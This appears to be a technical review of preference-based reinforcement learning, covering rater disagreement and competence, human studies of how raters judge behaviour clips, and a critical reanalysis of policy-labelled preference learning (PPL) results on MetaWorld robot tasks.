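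A model that can use a different style for each question avoids this trade-off, since it only needs to know which style is better for each. Missing information about preference strength should therefore matter less for a more capable model. However, the KL penalty creates a trade-off even when every prompt is handled separately. If π_ref gives two answers equal probability and β is 1, the optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.73 when the reward gap is 1, and 0.95 when it is 3. Error-free choices are the same in both cases. DPO trained on these choices keeps pushing the better answer's probability towards 1 whatever the true gap is, so the penalty no longer limits the policy as intended.

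One reply is that real raters make mistakes, especially when two answers are close in quality. Song and colleagues assume bounded rewards, which under the Bradley-Terry model rules out raters who never make mistakes. The reply fails if mistakes have other causes, such as tiredness.

Numerical scores would supply the missing information more directly. When each trajectory has a score that is correct on average, Ren and Xie's bound doesn't contain the factor that grows exponentially with kH. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors. Such scores are harder to get from people, since one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Raters could instead see each style's answers to all three questions together and choose one set. Their choice would show whether the drug question outweighs the others.

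### Raters who disagree

Most training pipelines fit one set of scores to the choices of many people. If those people want different things, the fitted ranking can depend on which answers the generating policy produced.

Take three answers to the same prompt and two groups of error-free raters. Sixty percent of raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. In the pooled data, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. Now fit a single Bradley-Terry model to pairs sampled from policies that produce C more or less often:

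| Share of answers A, B and C | Fitted probability that A beats B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.42 | B |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.50 | A and B tie |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.55 | A |
| 50%, 50%, none | 0.60 | A |

The raters are the same in every row. When C is common, B gains because it always beats C, while A loses to C in 40% of comparisons. This puts B above A even though most raters prefer A to B. When all pairs are equally common, the fitted model ranks answers by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the *Borda count*. Otherwise, the more common pairs count for more.

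If a single Bradley-Terry rater had made all the choices, the mix of pairs would affect only the precision of the estimates. With several kinds of raters, no single set of scores fits every pair, so the fitted scores are a compromise that depends on the mix. The behaviour policy therefore affects the result even though none of these raters considered which policy produced the answers.

Policy labels can partly correct this. A developer who knows how likely the generator was to write each answer can give more weight to pairs with rare answers, to imitate a dataset in which A, B and C were equally common. The correction becomes unreliable if C is very rare, and impossible if it never appears. The developer must also choose which mix to imitate. For language models, giving every possible text an equal share would make no sense, because nearly all possible texts are gibberish.

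Reweighting makes the result independent of the generator, but it doesn't show that the raters disagree about A, or how strongly. The 60% might barely prefer A to B while the 40% find A offensive, or the reverse. Choosing between A and B requires knowing who prefers which and by how much, and deciding how to weigh the two groups against each other.

### Can binary choices reveal groups of raters?

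If each rater judges only one pair, the data may not even show that groups exist. Compare three populations:

- Half the raters rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A.
- Half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B.
- Every rater is indifferent and picks at random.

Each answer wins half of its comparisons in all three populations, so no number of pairwise comparisons can distinguish the populations. The difference could matter to a developer who wants an answer that nobody ranks last, which is B in the first population and A in the second.

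Asking each rater to pick the best of all three answers would distinguish the populations. In the first, nobody would pick B, in the second, nobody would pick A, and in the third, each answer would get a third of the votes. Giving each rater several pairs would also work if the dataset recorded which choices came from the same person. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but C to B in the second. In this example, rater identifiers provide information that no description of the generating policy could.

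### Raters with different levels of skill

Raters can also agree on what is good but differ in how reliably they recognise it. One way to model this is to multiply every score gap by the rater's *competence*. For a gap of 2, a rater with competence 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with competence 0.2 picks it 60% of the time. If each rater supplies half the labels for every pair, pooling their choices makes the gaps look smaller, but the better answer in each pair is still chosen more often.

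The inferred ranking can change when a careful rater and a careless rater label different pairs. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and C is better than B by 2. The careful rater compares A with B and picks A 73% of the time, which implies a gap of 1. The careless rater compares C with B and picks C 60% of the time, which implies a gap of only 0.4. A model that treats the raters as one person ranks A above C, although C is the best answer. Having both raters judge some of the same pairs would reveal the difference in competence, if the dataset records who made each choice.

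In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues study this problem together with poor coverage. They start from an offline dataset labelled by a rater of limited competence, which may be biased or contain the wrong kind of behaviour. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning, uses the dataset to form a prior over possible rewards and environments, then explores online to find the best policy. They prove limits on how far its final policy falls short of the best one, averaged over that prior.

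*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents a related algorithm that handles several raters of varying competence in a simpler setting, where each choice is a single action. In tests against DPO and a similar offline method, Agnihotri reports that new data from the current policy were necessary for the best results when the reference policy was far from optimal. Modelling raters' competence helps an algorithm decide how much to trust old comparisons, but the algorithm still has to collect new ones for behaviour that the old ones don't cover.

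## Studies of people: what raters judge when they compare

The case for policy labels assumes that raters judge a clip by how the policy that produced it would have continued. To test this, researchers could show two groups of raters the same pair of clips. They would tell one group that a skilled controller made the first clip and a poor controller made the second, and tell the other group the reverse. If raters judge by behaviour-policy regret, the two groups should choose differently. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, but several studies test parts of the assumption.

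### Looking past the end of a clip

For their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and taught them a delivery game. The player drives a van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and either ends the game. Each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and some cells hold a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. Participants first drove the van on practice maps, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of paths. The researchers discarded the answers of people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

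Knox and colleagues first checked whether anything besides a path's partial return, the money earned along it, affected people's choices. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they measured how much each path improved the van's position, using the change in V\* from start to end. People tended to prefer the path with the bigger improvement, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

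The researchers then compared how well two scores predicted people's choices. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for what they call regret. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice a person made. Neither score predicts individual choices well, but regret improves on guessing by nearly twice as much as partial return does.

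The choice between regret and partial return also affected training. With sets of roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, although the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest sets. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. If anything, the test favoured partial return, because Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve its results. Without that batch, the policies learned with partial return did worse than random driving.

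Regret in this study means V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), so the results support optimal advantage over partial return. They aren't evidence for behaviour-policy regret, because the experiment didn't vary what participants knew about the policy that produced a path.

The results don't show that people imagine perfect driving either. Suppose two paths cost the same, but one ends two cells from the destination and the other eight cells away. A perfect driver would save $6 by starting from the nearer cell, and a careless driver who needs two moves per cell would save $12. A rater who imagines either driver will prefer the path that ends nearer. Participants had just driven the van themselves, so they may have imagined carrying on from where the path ended.

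Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a score that allows for this. Their *bootstrapped return* adds the rater's own estimate of what comes next to the partial return:

$$S = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

V doesn't have to be accurate. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly, and a rater wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. The rater therefore prefers a path to the left. An algorithm that assumes optimal advantage and is given the real map will infer a large reward on the left. An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the preference to V instead, and still learn that the rater only wants the treasure.

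Marklund and Van Roy prove that any pair of r and V that fits all of a person's preferences between clips contains a reward that correctly ranks complete futures. The proof assumes that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it, and that where a clip ends has no permanent effect on that imagined future. They also recover the right reward from simulated raters with false beliefs, but they don't test the score on people.

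If their score is right, the algorithm doesn't need a policy label, even when raters care a great deal about what happens after a clip. V gives each end state one value, whichever policy reached it, and the algorithm can learn those values from the comparisons. It would need a label only if raters imagined different futures for different controllers. Even then, the controller's name might be enough, because the algorithm could learn a separate V for each controller without knowing its action probabilities.

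### Whose future does the rater imagine?

The study closest to the missing experiment is *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, by Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025). They primed raters with different impressions of how capable an agent was, which changed the raters' preferences by a statistically significant amount. So raters don't always imagine an optimal continuation.

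However, the agent in this study is the one the comparisons will train, which may not be the policy that made the clips. The two are nearly the same when an algorithm trains on clips of its own recent behaviour, as in Christiano and colleagues' system, but they can differ a lot in an old dataset. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can drive along the edge of a cliff or take a longer road inland. Suppose an expert drove both recorded routes, and the developer is training a much clumsier driver. Behaviour-policy regret favours the cliff road, because the expert would have arrived safely. A rater thinking about the new driver would choose the inland road, and a correct label saying "expert" would lead the algorithm to misinterpret that choice.

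Dandekar and colleagues score a clip by its advantage under the policy that the rater imagines, π_b. If the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting, Q^{π_b}(s_t,a_t) is r_t + V^{π_b}(s_{t+1}), so the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[Q^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)-V^{\pi_b}(s_t)\right]=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t+V^{\pi_b}(s_T)-V^{\pi_b}(s_0)$$

When two clips have the same starting state and the same imagined policy, the last term also cancels. This leaves Marklund and Van Roy's score, with V^{π_b} as the rater's estimate of the future.

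Dandekar and colleagues also argue that raters should hold whichever belief leads to the best trained policy, given the pairs they will compare. With unlimited, error-free comparisons and an agent that can learn any policy, raters should assume optimal behaviour. With limited data or a limited agent, that assumption can lead to worse policies than a more modest belief, as it often did in simulations. On this view, the policy that matters is the one the agent can learn, and how the clips were made is relevant only if it gives the rater information about that policy.

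Cho and colleagues could reply that they are describing how raters judge, whether or not raters ought to judge that way. If raters do judge each clip by how well the policy that produced it is likely to do, an algorithm with policy labels can correct for it. But this reply needs evidence that raters think about that policy, and the priming study shows only that they think about the agent's ability.

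### Rewarding improvement

A study of teaching gives better evidence that people respond to the policy they are watching. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

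The researchers told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them by an unnecessarily long route, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. Each dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the alright dog's route, so all participants judged the same first step.

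| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and punished it otherwise. The feedback they gave the bad dog differed significantly from what they gave each of the other two. Their judgement of a single action therefore depended on the policy they thought they were watching, which seems to support policy labels.

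But behaviour-policy regret predicts the opposite pattern. It compares Q^π with V\*, and V\* is the same for all three dogs. If the bad dog goes back to its old habits after the first step, it will walk through the green cells, so its Q^π is the lowest and its step should get the worst feedback. Even if participants thought the bad dog had changed and would now finish the alright route, its step should have scored no better than the same step by a dog that always took that route, yet it got the best feedback.

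MacGlashan and colleagues explain the result with a different score, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), which measures how much better an action is than what the same policy usually does. A bad dog has a low V^π, so a mediocre step scores above zero. The score also shrinks to zero as a learner comes to take the right action every time. That would explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, though the trainers may just have been tired. The fit isn't perfect, because people punished an alright dog for taking its usual route, which should score about zero.

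The difference between the two scores matters most when clips come from different policies. Suppose both block controllers hold on to the block at the carry step, where the poor controller usually lets go. Behaviour-policy regret is 0 for both, since the risk of dropping the block has passed, so a rater who uses it has no preference. Compared with its usual performance, the poor controller has gained 0.8 and the skilled controller has gained nothing, so a rater who rewards improvement prefers the poor controller's clip with probability 0.69. An algorithm that assumes the wrong score would still misinterpret the rater's choice, even with accurate labels.

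MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH, which treats feedback as an estimate of how much an action improves on the learner's current policy, and used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. COACH needs the probability the learner gave to each action, which is always available because the learner is the one acting. Raters also need to know the current policy to judge improvement, and MacGlashan and colleagues note that in practice trainers estimate it by watching the learner act. A rater who sees two short clips from an unknown source has little evidence for such an estimate.

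Teaching a dog also differs from comparing recorded clips, because a trainer may knowingly praise a mediocre step to encourage a poor learner. Still, some raters probably think of themselves as teachers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites research by Treiman and colleagues, who found that people adjust their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm.

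### Judging decisions by results

Behaviour-policy regret and optimal advantage both average over luck, so a rater who used either score would ignore how an action turned out. People find this hard. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a man with heart trouble could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

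Across all matched cases, ratings were 0.70 higher after a success. The students knew the odds, so they learned nothing more from the result about whether the decision was wise. In a later experiment, people said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but outcomes still did.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success than after a failure, depending on whether the patient or the physician had made it. The effect was 0.64 standard deviations even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

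These participants rated written cases one at a time. Raters in RLHF compare two behaviours side by side, which might make it easier to notice that two decisions are equally good. Baron and Hershey's students saw both versions of each case, spread through a questionnaire, and gave them the same rating 46% of the time. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer. But a rater who must pick one of two equally good decisions may well use the outcome to break the tie.

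Policy labels can't correct for this bias, as the earlier example of the safe action and the gamble showed. Telling raters which policy they are watching might not help much either, because the people in these studies already knew the relevant odds.

Judging by results can be sensible when raters don't know the odds. Baron and Hershey point out that a good outcome is evidence of a good decision if the judge can't see what the decision-maker knew. The same is true when raters don't know which controller made a clip. If half of the clips come from the skilled block controller and half from the one that succeeds 20% of the time, a successful clip came from the skilled controller with probability 1/(1 + 0.2) = 0.83. A rater who wants to reward skill should therefore favour success. Telling the rater which controller made each clip would remove this reason to favour success, but it might not remove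 the rater's bias towards good outcomes.

### The psychological case for regret

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* bases its case for behaviour-policy regret on psychology. It cites research by Tversky and colleagues on how people simulate future events, and by Kahneman and Miller and by Byrne on how people compare what happened with what might have happened. From this it concludes that raters judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining where it leads and comparing it with the alternatives. The paper presents an argument, a training method and benchmark experiments, but no new study of raters.

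Knox and colleagues' results fit the claim that raters consider future outcomes. But optimal advantage also accounts for future outcomes, and it compares an action with the best alternative, so these results can't favour behaviour-policy regret over optimal advantage. The paper that argues for behaviour-policy regret also needs to show that raters imagine what the generating model would have written, but the research it cites is about imagination in general.

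The regret that psychologists study is also a different quantity. Baron and Hershey describe regret theory, in which people compare the results of two choices given what actually happened. Someone who buys a share that then falls regrets not having kept the money, even if buying was the better bet. If it was, V\*(s) − Q^π(s,a) would be 0 however the share performed, provided the buyer went on to act well. Baron and Hershey found the psychological kind of regret in their gambling experiments. People rated a decision more highly if the option not chosen had turned out badly, so their counterfactual thinking was about actual results rather than averages.

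The argument is stronger when raters see more than the part they are judging. In the paper's setup, raters see complete answers and express preferences about the reasoning up to some point. They therefore see at least one way the generating model continued, which may affect how they judge the earlier steps. However, that continuation is also in the dataset, so an algorithm could use it without being told which policy produced it.

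The assumption can also hold by design if the raters are programs. Math-Shepherd labels a step in a mathematical solution by having a model continue from that step many times and counting the correct answers. This label estimates Q^π, where π is the model that wrote the continuations. If a different model wrote the step, the label should include the name of the model that continued it.

### Telling raters what to judge

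A developer could ask raters to use a particular score instead of working out which one they already use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports several attempts at this in the same delivery game. The researchers displayed each path's score next to it, taught participants to calculate the score, or changed only the question. Each experiment had a control group that received none of this.

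| Change | Target score | People (changed/control) | Shift towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on display | Partial return | 39/42 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Score on display | Optimal advantage | 43/42 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training | Optimal advantage | 10/10 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
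| Training, then a new game | Optimal advantage | 10/10 | None |
| New question | Partial return | 9/9 | Small but significant (p < 0.05) |
| New question | Optimal advantage | 9/9 | Small, not significant |

Showing raters the score works, but the developer would have to know the reward already, and then wouldn't need raters. Training them is more practical, though learning to calculate optimal advantage and then learning a new game seems to have exhausted people. They reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return.

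There was also less room for improvement. In the new game, optimal advantage predicted the choices of the untrained control group better than partial return predicted the choices of people trained to use partial return. People seem to judge by something close to optimal advantage without instruction, at least in a small grid where they know the rules and the rewards.

The new questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for optimal advantage. The researchers also tried the second question in a version of the game with tunnels that send the van to a random place, where a good decision can end badly, and the shift towards optimal advantage was also not significant there. A different question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", produced a significant shift towards optimal advantage, although the researchers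 had written it to make people count lucky and unlucky results. The experiments show that wording matters, but with about ten people in each group, they were too small to settle how best to word a question.

Most of the changes also improved the learned rewards. The exception was training people to use partial return in the original game, which made the rewards worse even though people followed the instructions. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return. They also suggest asking for more than one kind of judgement. Judgements based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while those based on optimal advantage show that buying a ticket is a mistake, so a dataset with both would contain more information than a dataset with only one.

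If instructions can get raters to assume that the behaviour continues competently, the algorithm doesn't need a policy label. None of the experiments tried to make people judge by behaviour-policy regret. To do that, a developer would have to tell raters about the policy they were watching, which means knowing the policy before collecting the comparisons.

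## Simulated robots: tests with and without policy labels

No study has yet shown that people judge clips by behaviour-policy regret, but policy labels might still help an algorithm train better policies. The main evidence that they do comes from Cho and colleagues, who trained a simulated robot arm with and without the labels. In these experiments, a program compared the clips instead of people.

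### Data, methods and scores

The arm had six tasks from MetaWorld, a widely used benchmark: moving an object between bins, pressing a button, opening a door, opening a drawer, sliding a plate to a target and sweeping an object into a hole. For each task, Cho and colleagues took two partly trained controllers, which succeeded in about 50% and about 20% of attempts. They ran the controllers for 250 steps at a time with random noise added to the actions, then sampled 64-step segments from the recordings.

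The *homogeneous* datasets contain only segments from the 50% controller, while the heterogeneous datasets mix segments from both. Each type has a *dense* version, which compares every pair of segments, and a *sparse* version, which uses each segment in only one comparison. In the original design by Hejna and colleagues, the dense version had 2,500 segments, enough for about three million pairs, and the sparse version had 20,000 segments but only 10,000 pairs. The sparse version therefore covers more of the robot's behaviour but has far fewer comparisons.

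Cho and colleagues compared PPL, which uses policy labels, with CPL, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and P-IQL, which don't. SFT imitates the preferred segments and otherwise ignores the comparisons. P-IQL first learns a reward from the comparisons, then trains a policy on it with implicit Q-learning, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

Each method ran four times with different random seeds. The scoring rule comes from Hejna and colleagues. They tested the policy on 25 attempts every 5,000 training steps, averaged the results over eight neighbouring tests and all runs, and reported the highest average. They chose this as a compromise, because methods like CPL can overfit if training continues too long. But the rule assumes that a developer knows when to stop, and it favours methods whose success rate fluctuates.

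### How the simulated rater judged

Cho and colleagues write that they labelled the pairs by "estimated regret". In their terminology this should mean V\*(s) − Q^π(s,a), but they appear to have used optimal advantage instead. They aimed to follow the labelling procedure of Hejna and colleagues, and cite it explicitly for their online experiments. That procedure scores a segment of k steps by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t\left[Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\right]=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^k V^*(s_k)-V^*(s_0)$$

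This formula does not depend on which controller produced the segment. To use behaviour-policy regret, the program would need separate estimates of Q^π for the 50% and 20% controllers. Cho and colleagues describe only one source of value estimates, a controller trained until it always succeeded.

If so, the simulated rater judged by the score CPL assumes rather than the one PPL assumes. With such a rater, as in the fork example, mixing controllers doesn't distort the comparisons. The experiments can still show whether PPL trains better policies than CPL, but likelihood mismatch would not explain any difference.

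The experiments also can't test whether policy labels help an algorithm tell bad policies from bad luck, because the formula holds only in deterministic environments and Hejna and colleagues modified the tasks to remove randomness from the rewards.

The labels contain errors because the program has to estimate V\*. Hejna and colleagues estimated optimal advantage in four ways that should agree in theory, but the results differed. To reduce the errors, they trained the value estimates on the recorded behaviour as well as on new attempts. Cho and colleagues skipped this step and acknowledge that their labels may be noisier as a result. The errors are probably worse for the 20% controller, whose mistakes lead to situations that a successful controller rarely encounters. The four learning methods being compared all had the same labels, but some may be less affected by errors than others.

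### Success rates

Each cell gives success rates in percent for PPL / CPL / P-IQL / SFT, with the best in bold. The last row gives averages calculated from the published figures.

| Task | Homogeneous, dense | Homogeneous, sparse | Heterogeneous, dense | Heterogeneous, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | **84** / 23 / 62 / 40 | **87** / 27 / 72 / 34 | **60** / 1 / 51 / 19 | **84** / 18 / 48 / 12 |
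| Button Press | **80** / 64 / 72 / 72 | **87** / 64 / 75 / 67 | **74** / 50 / 63 / 64 | **84** / 51 / 71 / 64 |
| Door Open | 39 / 29 / 48 / **48** | 49 / 29 / **59** / 31 | 26 / 17 / **32** / 26 | 34 / 19 / **44** / 18 |
| Drawer Open | **69** / 54 / 58 / 56 | **69** / 50 / 51 / 55 | **59** / 26 / 42 / 32 | **61** / 32 / 48 / 39 |
| Plate Slide | 65 / 66 / **71** / 65 | 64 / 65 / **76** / 67 | **70** / 59 / 67 / 63 | 71 / 67 / **72** / 71 |
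| Sweep Into | **73** / 70 / 66 / 70 | 74 / 73 / **79** / 78 | 57 / 51 / **59** / 53 | 63 / 56 / **64** / 61 |
| Average | **68** / 51 / 63 / 58 | **72** / 51 / 69 / 55 | **57** / 34 / 52 / 43 | **66** / 40 / 58 / 44 |

PPL beats CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, but is the best of the four methods in only 14. Twelve of those 14 come from Bin Picking, Button Press and Drawer Open, where PPL is best on every dataset. In four of the 14, PPL's lead over the runner-up is smaller than the variation between runs reported for at least one of the two methods. Cho and colleagues write that PPL "consistently outperforms other methods", which is true of the averages but not of the individual tasks.

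PPL's lead over CPL grows from 17 points with one controller to 23 with two on dense data, and from 21 to 26 on sparse data. Roughly three-quarters of the two-controller lead is therefore already present when all the data come from a single controller. If PPL did well because it uses labels showing which controller produced each segment, the lead should be much larger with two controllers than with one.

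Bin Picking has a large effect on these averages, because PPL leads CPL by about 60 points there on every dataset. If we exclude it, PPL's average lead grows from 9 points with one controller to 16 with more than one on dense data, and from 13 to 18 on sparse data. This fits the case for labels better than the full averages do, although at least half of the lead remains with one controller.

On all four datasets, CPL also does worse on average than SFT, which simply imitates the preferred segments. These include the homogeneous datasets, so mixed data can't fully explain CPL's poor results. Much of PPL's lead may therefore reflect how badly CPL did in these experiments.

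P-IQL is a stronger competitor, winning nine of the 24 combinations without any policy labels. PPL's average lead over it is 3 to 8 points, or 1 to 5 without Bin Picking. Adding the poor controller's segments lowers both methods' scores by about 10 points on dense data, but on sparse data it lowers P-IQL's by 11 and PPL's by 6. PPL needs only about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL because it trains no reward model or value functions. CPL shares this advantage, which is unrelated to policy labels.

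In Cho and colleagues' results with one controller, P-IQL scores 6 points higher on sparse data than on dense data, and PPL scores 4 points higher. This contradicts their claim that only PPL does better on sparse data, from which they conclude that it benefits more from varied behaviour.

The low success rates for Door Open may have a different cause. PPL earned the highest total reward of any method on this task but opened the door less often than P-IQL. Cho and colleagues suggest that the task's reward is badly designed, so a policy can collect a lot of reward without finishing. The simulated rater used values based on that reward, so it may have preferred clips that didn't lead to an open door.

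### The same methods on CPL's original data

Cho and colleagues also ran PPL and CPL on the datasets that Hejna and colleagues published, and the two methods performed about equally. On the dense version, PPL averages 65% and CPL 64%. On the sparse version, PPL averages 63% and CPL 62%, but PPL's small advantage there depends on Bin Picking, where CPL's results varied widely between runs. Hejna and colleagues originally reported higher CPL scores of 67% and 68%.

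The table compares the dense versions of these datasets with the dense version of the new homogeneous data. The comparison is useful because these datasets also contain segments from a single partly trained controller for each task.

| Task | Controller's success in the original data | CPL / PPL on the original data | CPL / PPL on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Picking | 56% | 76 / 78 | 23 / 84 |
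| Button Press | 16% | 25 / 30 | 64 / 80 |
| Door Open | 54% | 76 / 77 | 29 / 39 |
| Drawer Open | 60% | 88 / 84 | 54 / 69 |
| Plate Slide | 34% | 45 / 42 | 66 / 65 |
| Sweep Into | 42% | 75 / 79 | 70 / 73 |
| Average | 44% | 64 / 65 | 51 / 68 |

PPL's average barely changes between the two datasets, while CPL's falls by 13 points. Cho and colleagues conclude that PPL is more robust to changes in data. But PPL also varies a lot on individual tasks. It gains 50 points on Button Press, where the original controller succeeded only 16% of the time, and loses 37 on Door Open.

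Since both datasets have one controller per task, something other than mixed sources must have reduced CPL's success. One possible cause is that Cho and colleagues kept the full recordings, whereas Hejna and colleagues cut each one once the robot had succeeded, so that successful moments wouldn't dominate the data. If a robot opens a drawer after 80 of 250 steps, many segments of the full recording show the drawer already open and reveal little about how to open it. The noisier labels may also have hurt CPL.

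Another possible cause is the lack of *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training to reduce overfitting. Hejna and colleagues found that dropout helped all their methods. Cho and colleagues used it when reproducing CPL on the original data but not in their main experiments. They write in an appendix that they changed only the dataset, but their list of settings contradicts this. PPL's extra terms may also reduce overfitting, in which case the lack of dropout would have hurt CPL more.

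### True labels and pseudo-labels

The test closest to this report's question compares two versions of PPL, one with true policy labels and one with pseudo-labels. With pseudo-labels, PPL is CPL with more weight on later actions. Cho and colleagues ran both versions on the two dense datasets and plotted the average success rate over the six tasks during training. Pseudo-labels did only slightly worse than true labels on homogeneous data, but much worse on heterogeneous data.

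The result on homogeneous data undermines the usual explanation of PPL's lead over CPL. PPL leads by 17 points with true labels. If it loses only a little of that lead with pseudo-labels, then most of the lead doesn't depend on knowing the behaviour policy. Apart from the labels, the two losses differ only in their weighting, and that difference is close to doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2. It's not obvious why this would help so much, because Hejna and colleagues found that CPL generally did well on the drawer task at every α they tried.

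The result on heterogeneous data is the best evidence that labels help. But if the simulated rater judged by optimal advantage, the labels may have helped by showing the algorithm which controller to imitate, and they didn't help by correcting a misinterpretation of the rater's choices.

This would happen if the experiments used the full KL divergence, as one appendix suggests they did. When one controller produced both segments in a pair, the loss's pull towards that controller and its push away from it partly cancel. When there are two controllers, the 50% controller probably produced most of the preferred segments in mixed pairs, so the overall pull is towards the better controller.

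True labels also help the algorithm account for noise in the recordings. Suppose a controller set the gripper to move by 0.5, but added noise changed this to 0.8. With a pseudo-label, the algorithm treats 0.8 as the controller's original action. A true label gives the controller's full action probabilities, which are higher near 0.5.

If the benefit comes from identifying the better controller, simply discarding all the segments from the 20% controller might work about as well. A developer would need to know only the controllers' names and success rates. In these experiments, every method did better on average with the 50% controller's data alone than with the mixture. CPL's success rate was 17 points higher on dense data, and even PPL with true labels was 11 points higher. Discarding segments might help less in practice, because it would leave less data. Cho and colleagues don't test this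 option.

### Learning online

In a second set of experiments, the arm learned from scratch and generated its own clips, so true labels were easy to record. Each comparison paired a 32-step segment from the newest version of the policy with one from a randomly chosen recent version. Cho and colleagues compared PPL with PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which learns a reward model and lets the robot explore before any comparisons. PPL reached a similar average success rate on five tasks with the same number of comparisons, no initial exploration phase and about 9% as many parameters.

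This shows that PPL can work online, but not that policy labels help it do so. Cho and colleagues report no online run of CPL or of PPL with pseudo-labels. PPL and PEBBLE also differ in how they learn and in how they choose clips for comparison. PPL sampled three times as many clips as it needed from the newest policy and kept those ranked highest by a regret score. Cho and colleagues note that their online results are quite sensitive to the choice of clips, so this step could have affected the outcome.

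### Evidence from other groups

No other group seems to have published a replication of PPL's robot results. Later comparisons of offline methods tend to include CPL and P-IQL but not PPL. One example is *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests methods on MetaWorld and simulated walking robots.

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest independent test. Its datasets for ten MetaWorld tasks contain equal numbers of segments from four controllers, ranging from poor to nearly perfect. On Door Open, the controllers succeeded in 2%, 41%, 83% and 100% of attempts. The simulated rater judged actions by how likely the best controller was to take them, which approximates optimal advantage and doesn't depend on which controller produced the segment.

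With 500 comparisons, CPL reached an average success rate of 68%, P-IQL 71%, and simple imitation of all the data 57%. Mixing data from four controllers therefore didn't stop CPL from learning from the comparisons. With only 50 comparisons, CPL fell to 43%, below imitation's 46%. These results fit the theory that mixed sources do no harm when raters judge by optimal advantage, provided there are enough comparisons.

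Taranovic and colleagues also tested a version of CPL with a KL term, which they describe as related to PPL. It scored 67%, about the same as ordinary CPL. This doesn't test policy labels, because the version that Hejna and colleagues define replaces all the controllers with a single reference policy trained to imitate the whole dataset. The algorithm has no information about which controller produced which segment.

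Taranovic and colleagues' method had the highest success rate, 78%, also without policy labels. It learns an advantage function from the comparisons, sums the advantages over each segment, and imitates every action in that segment more strongly if the total is high. When they instead weighted each action by its own estimated advantage, success fell to 67% or 63%, depending on the type of network. They argue that comparisons of whole segments contain too little information to score individual actions reliably.

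Weighting whole segments may also substitute for knowing which policy produced them. If a good controller produced a segment, most of its actions are probably good, so a high total is evidence about all of them. Taranovic and colleagues expect this to work less well when good and bad actions alternate within a segment, as they would with independent noise on each action. They criticise the datasets used for CPL and PPL for simulating poor performance this way. The criticism is only partly fair, because those datasets came from controllers that really were unskilled, with noise added on top.

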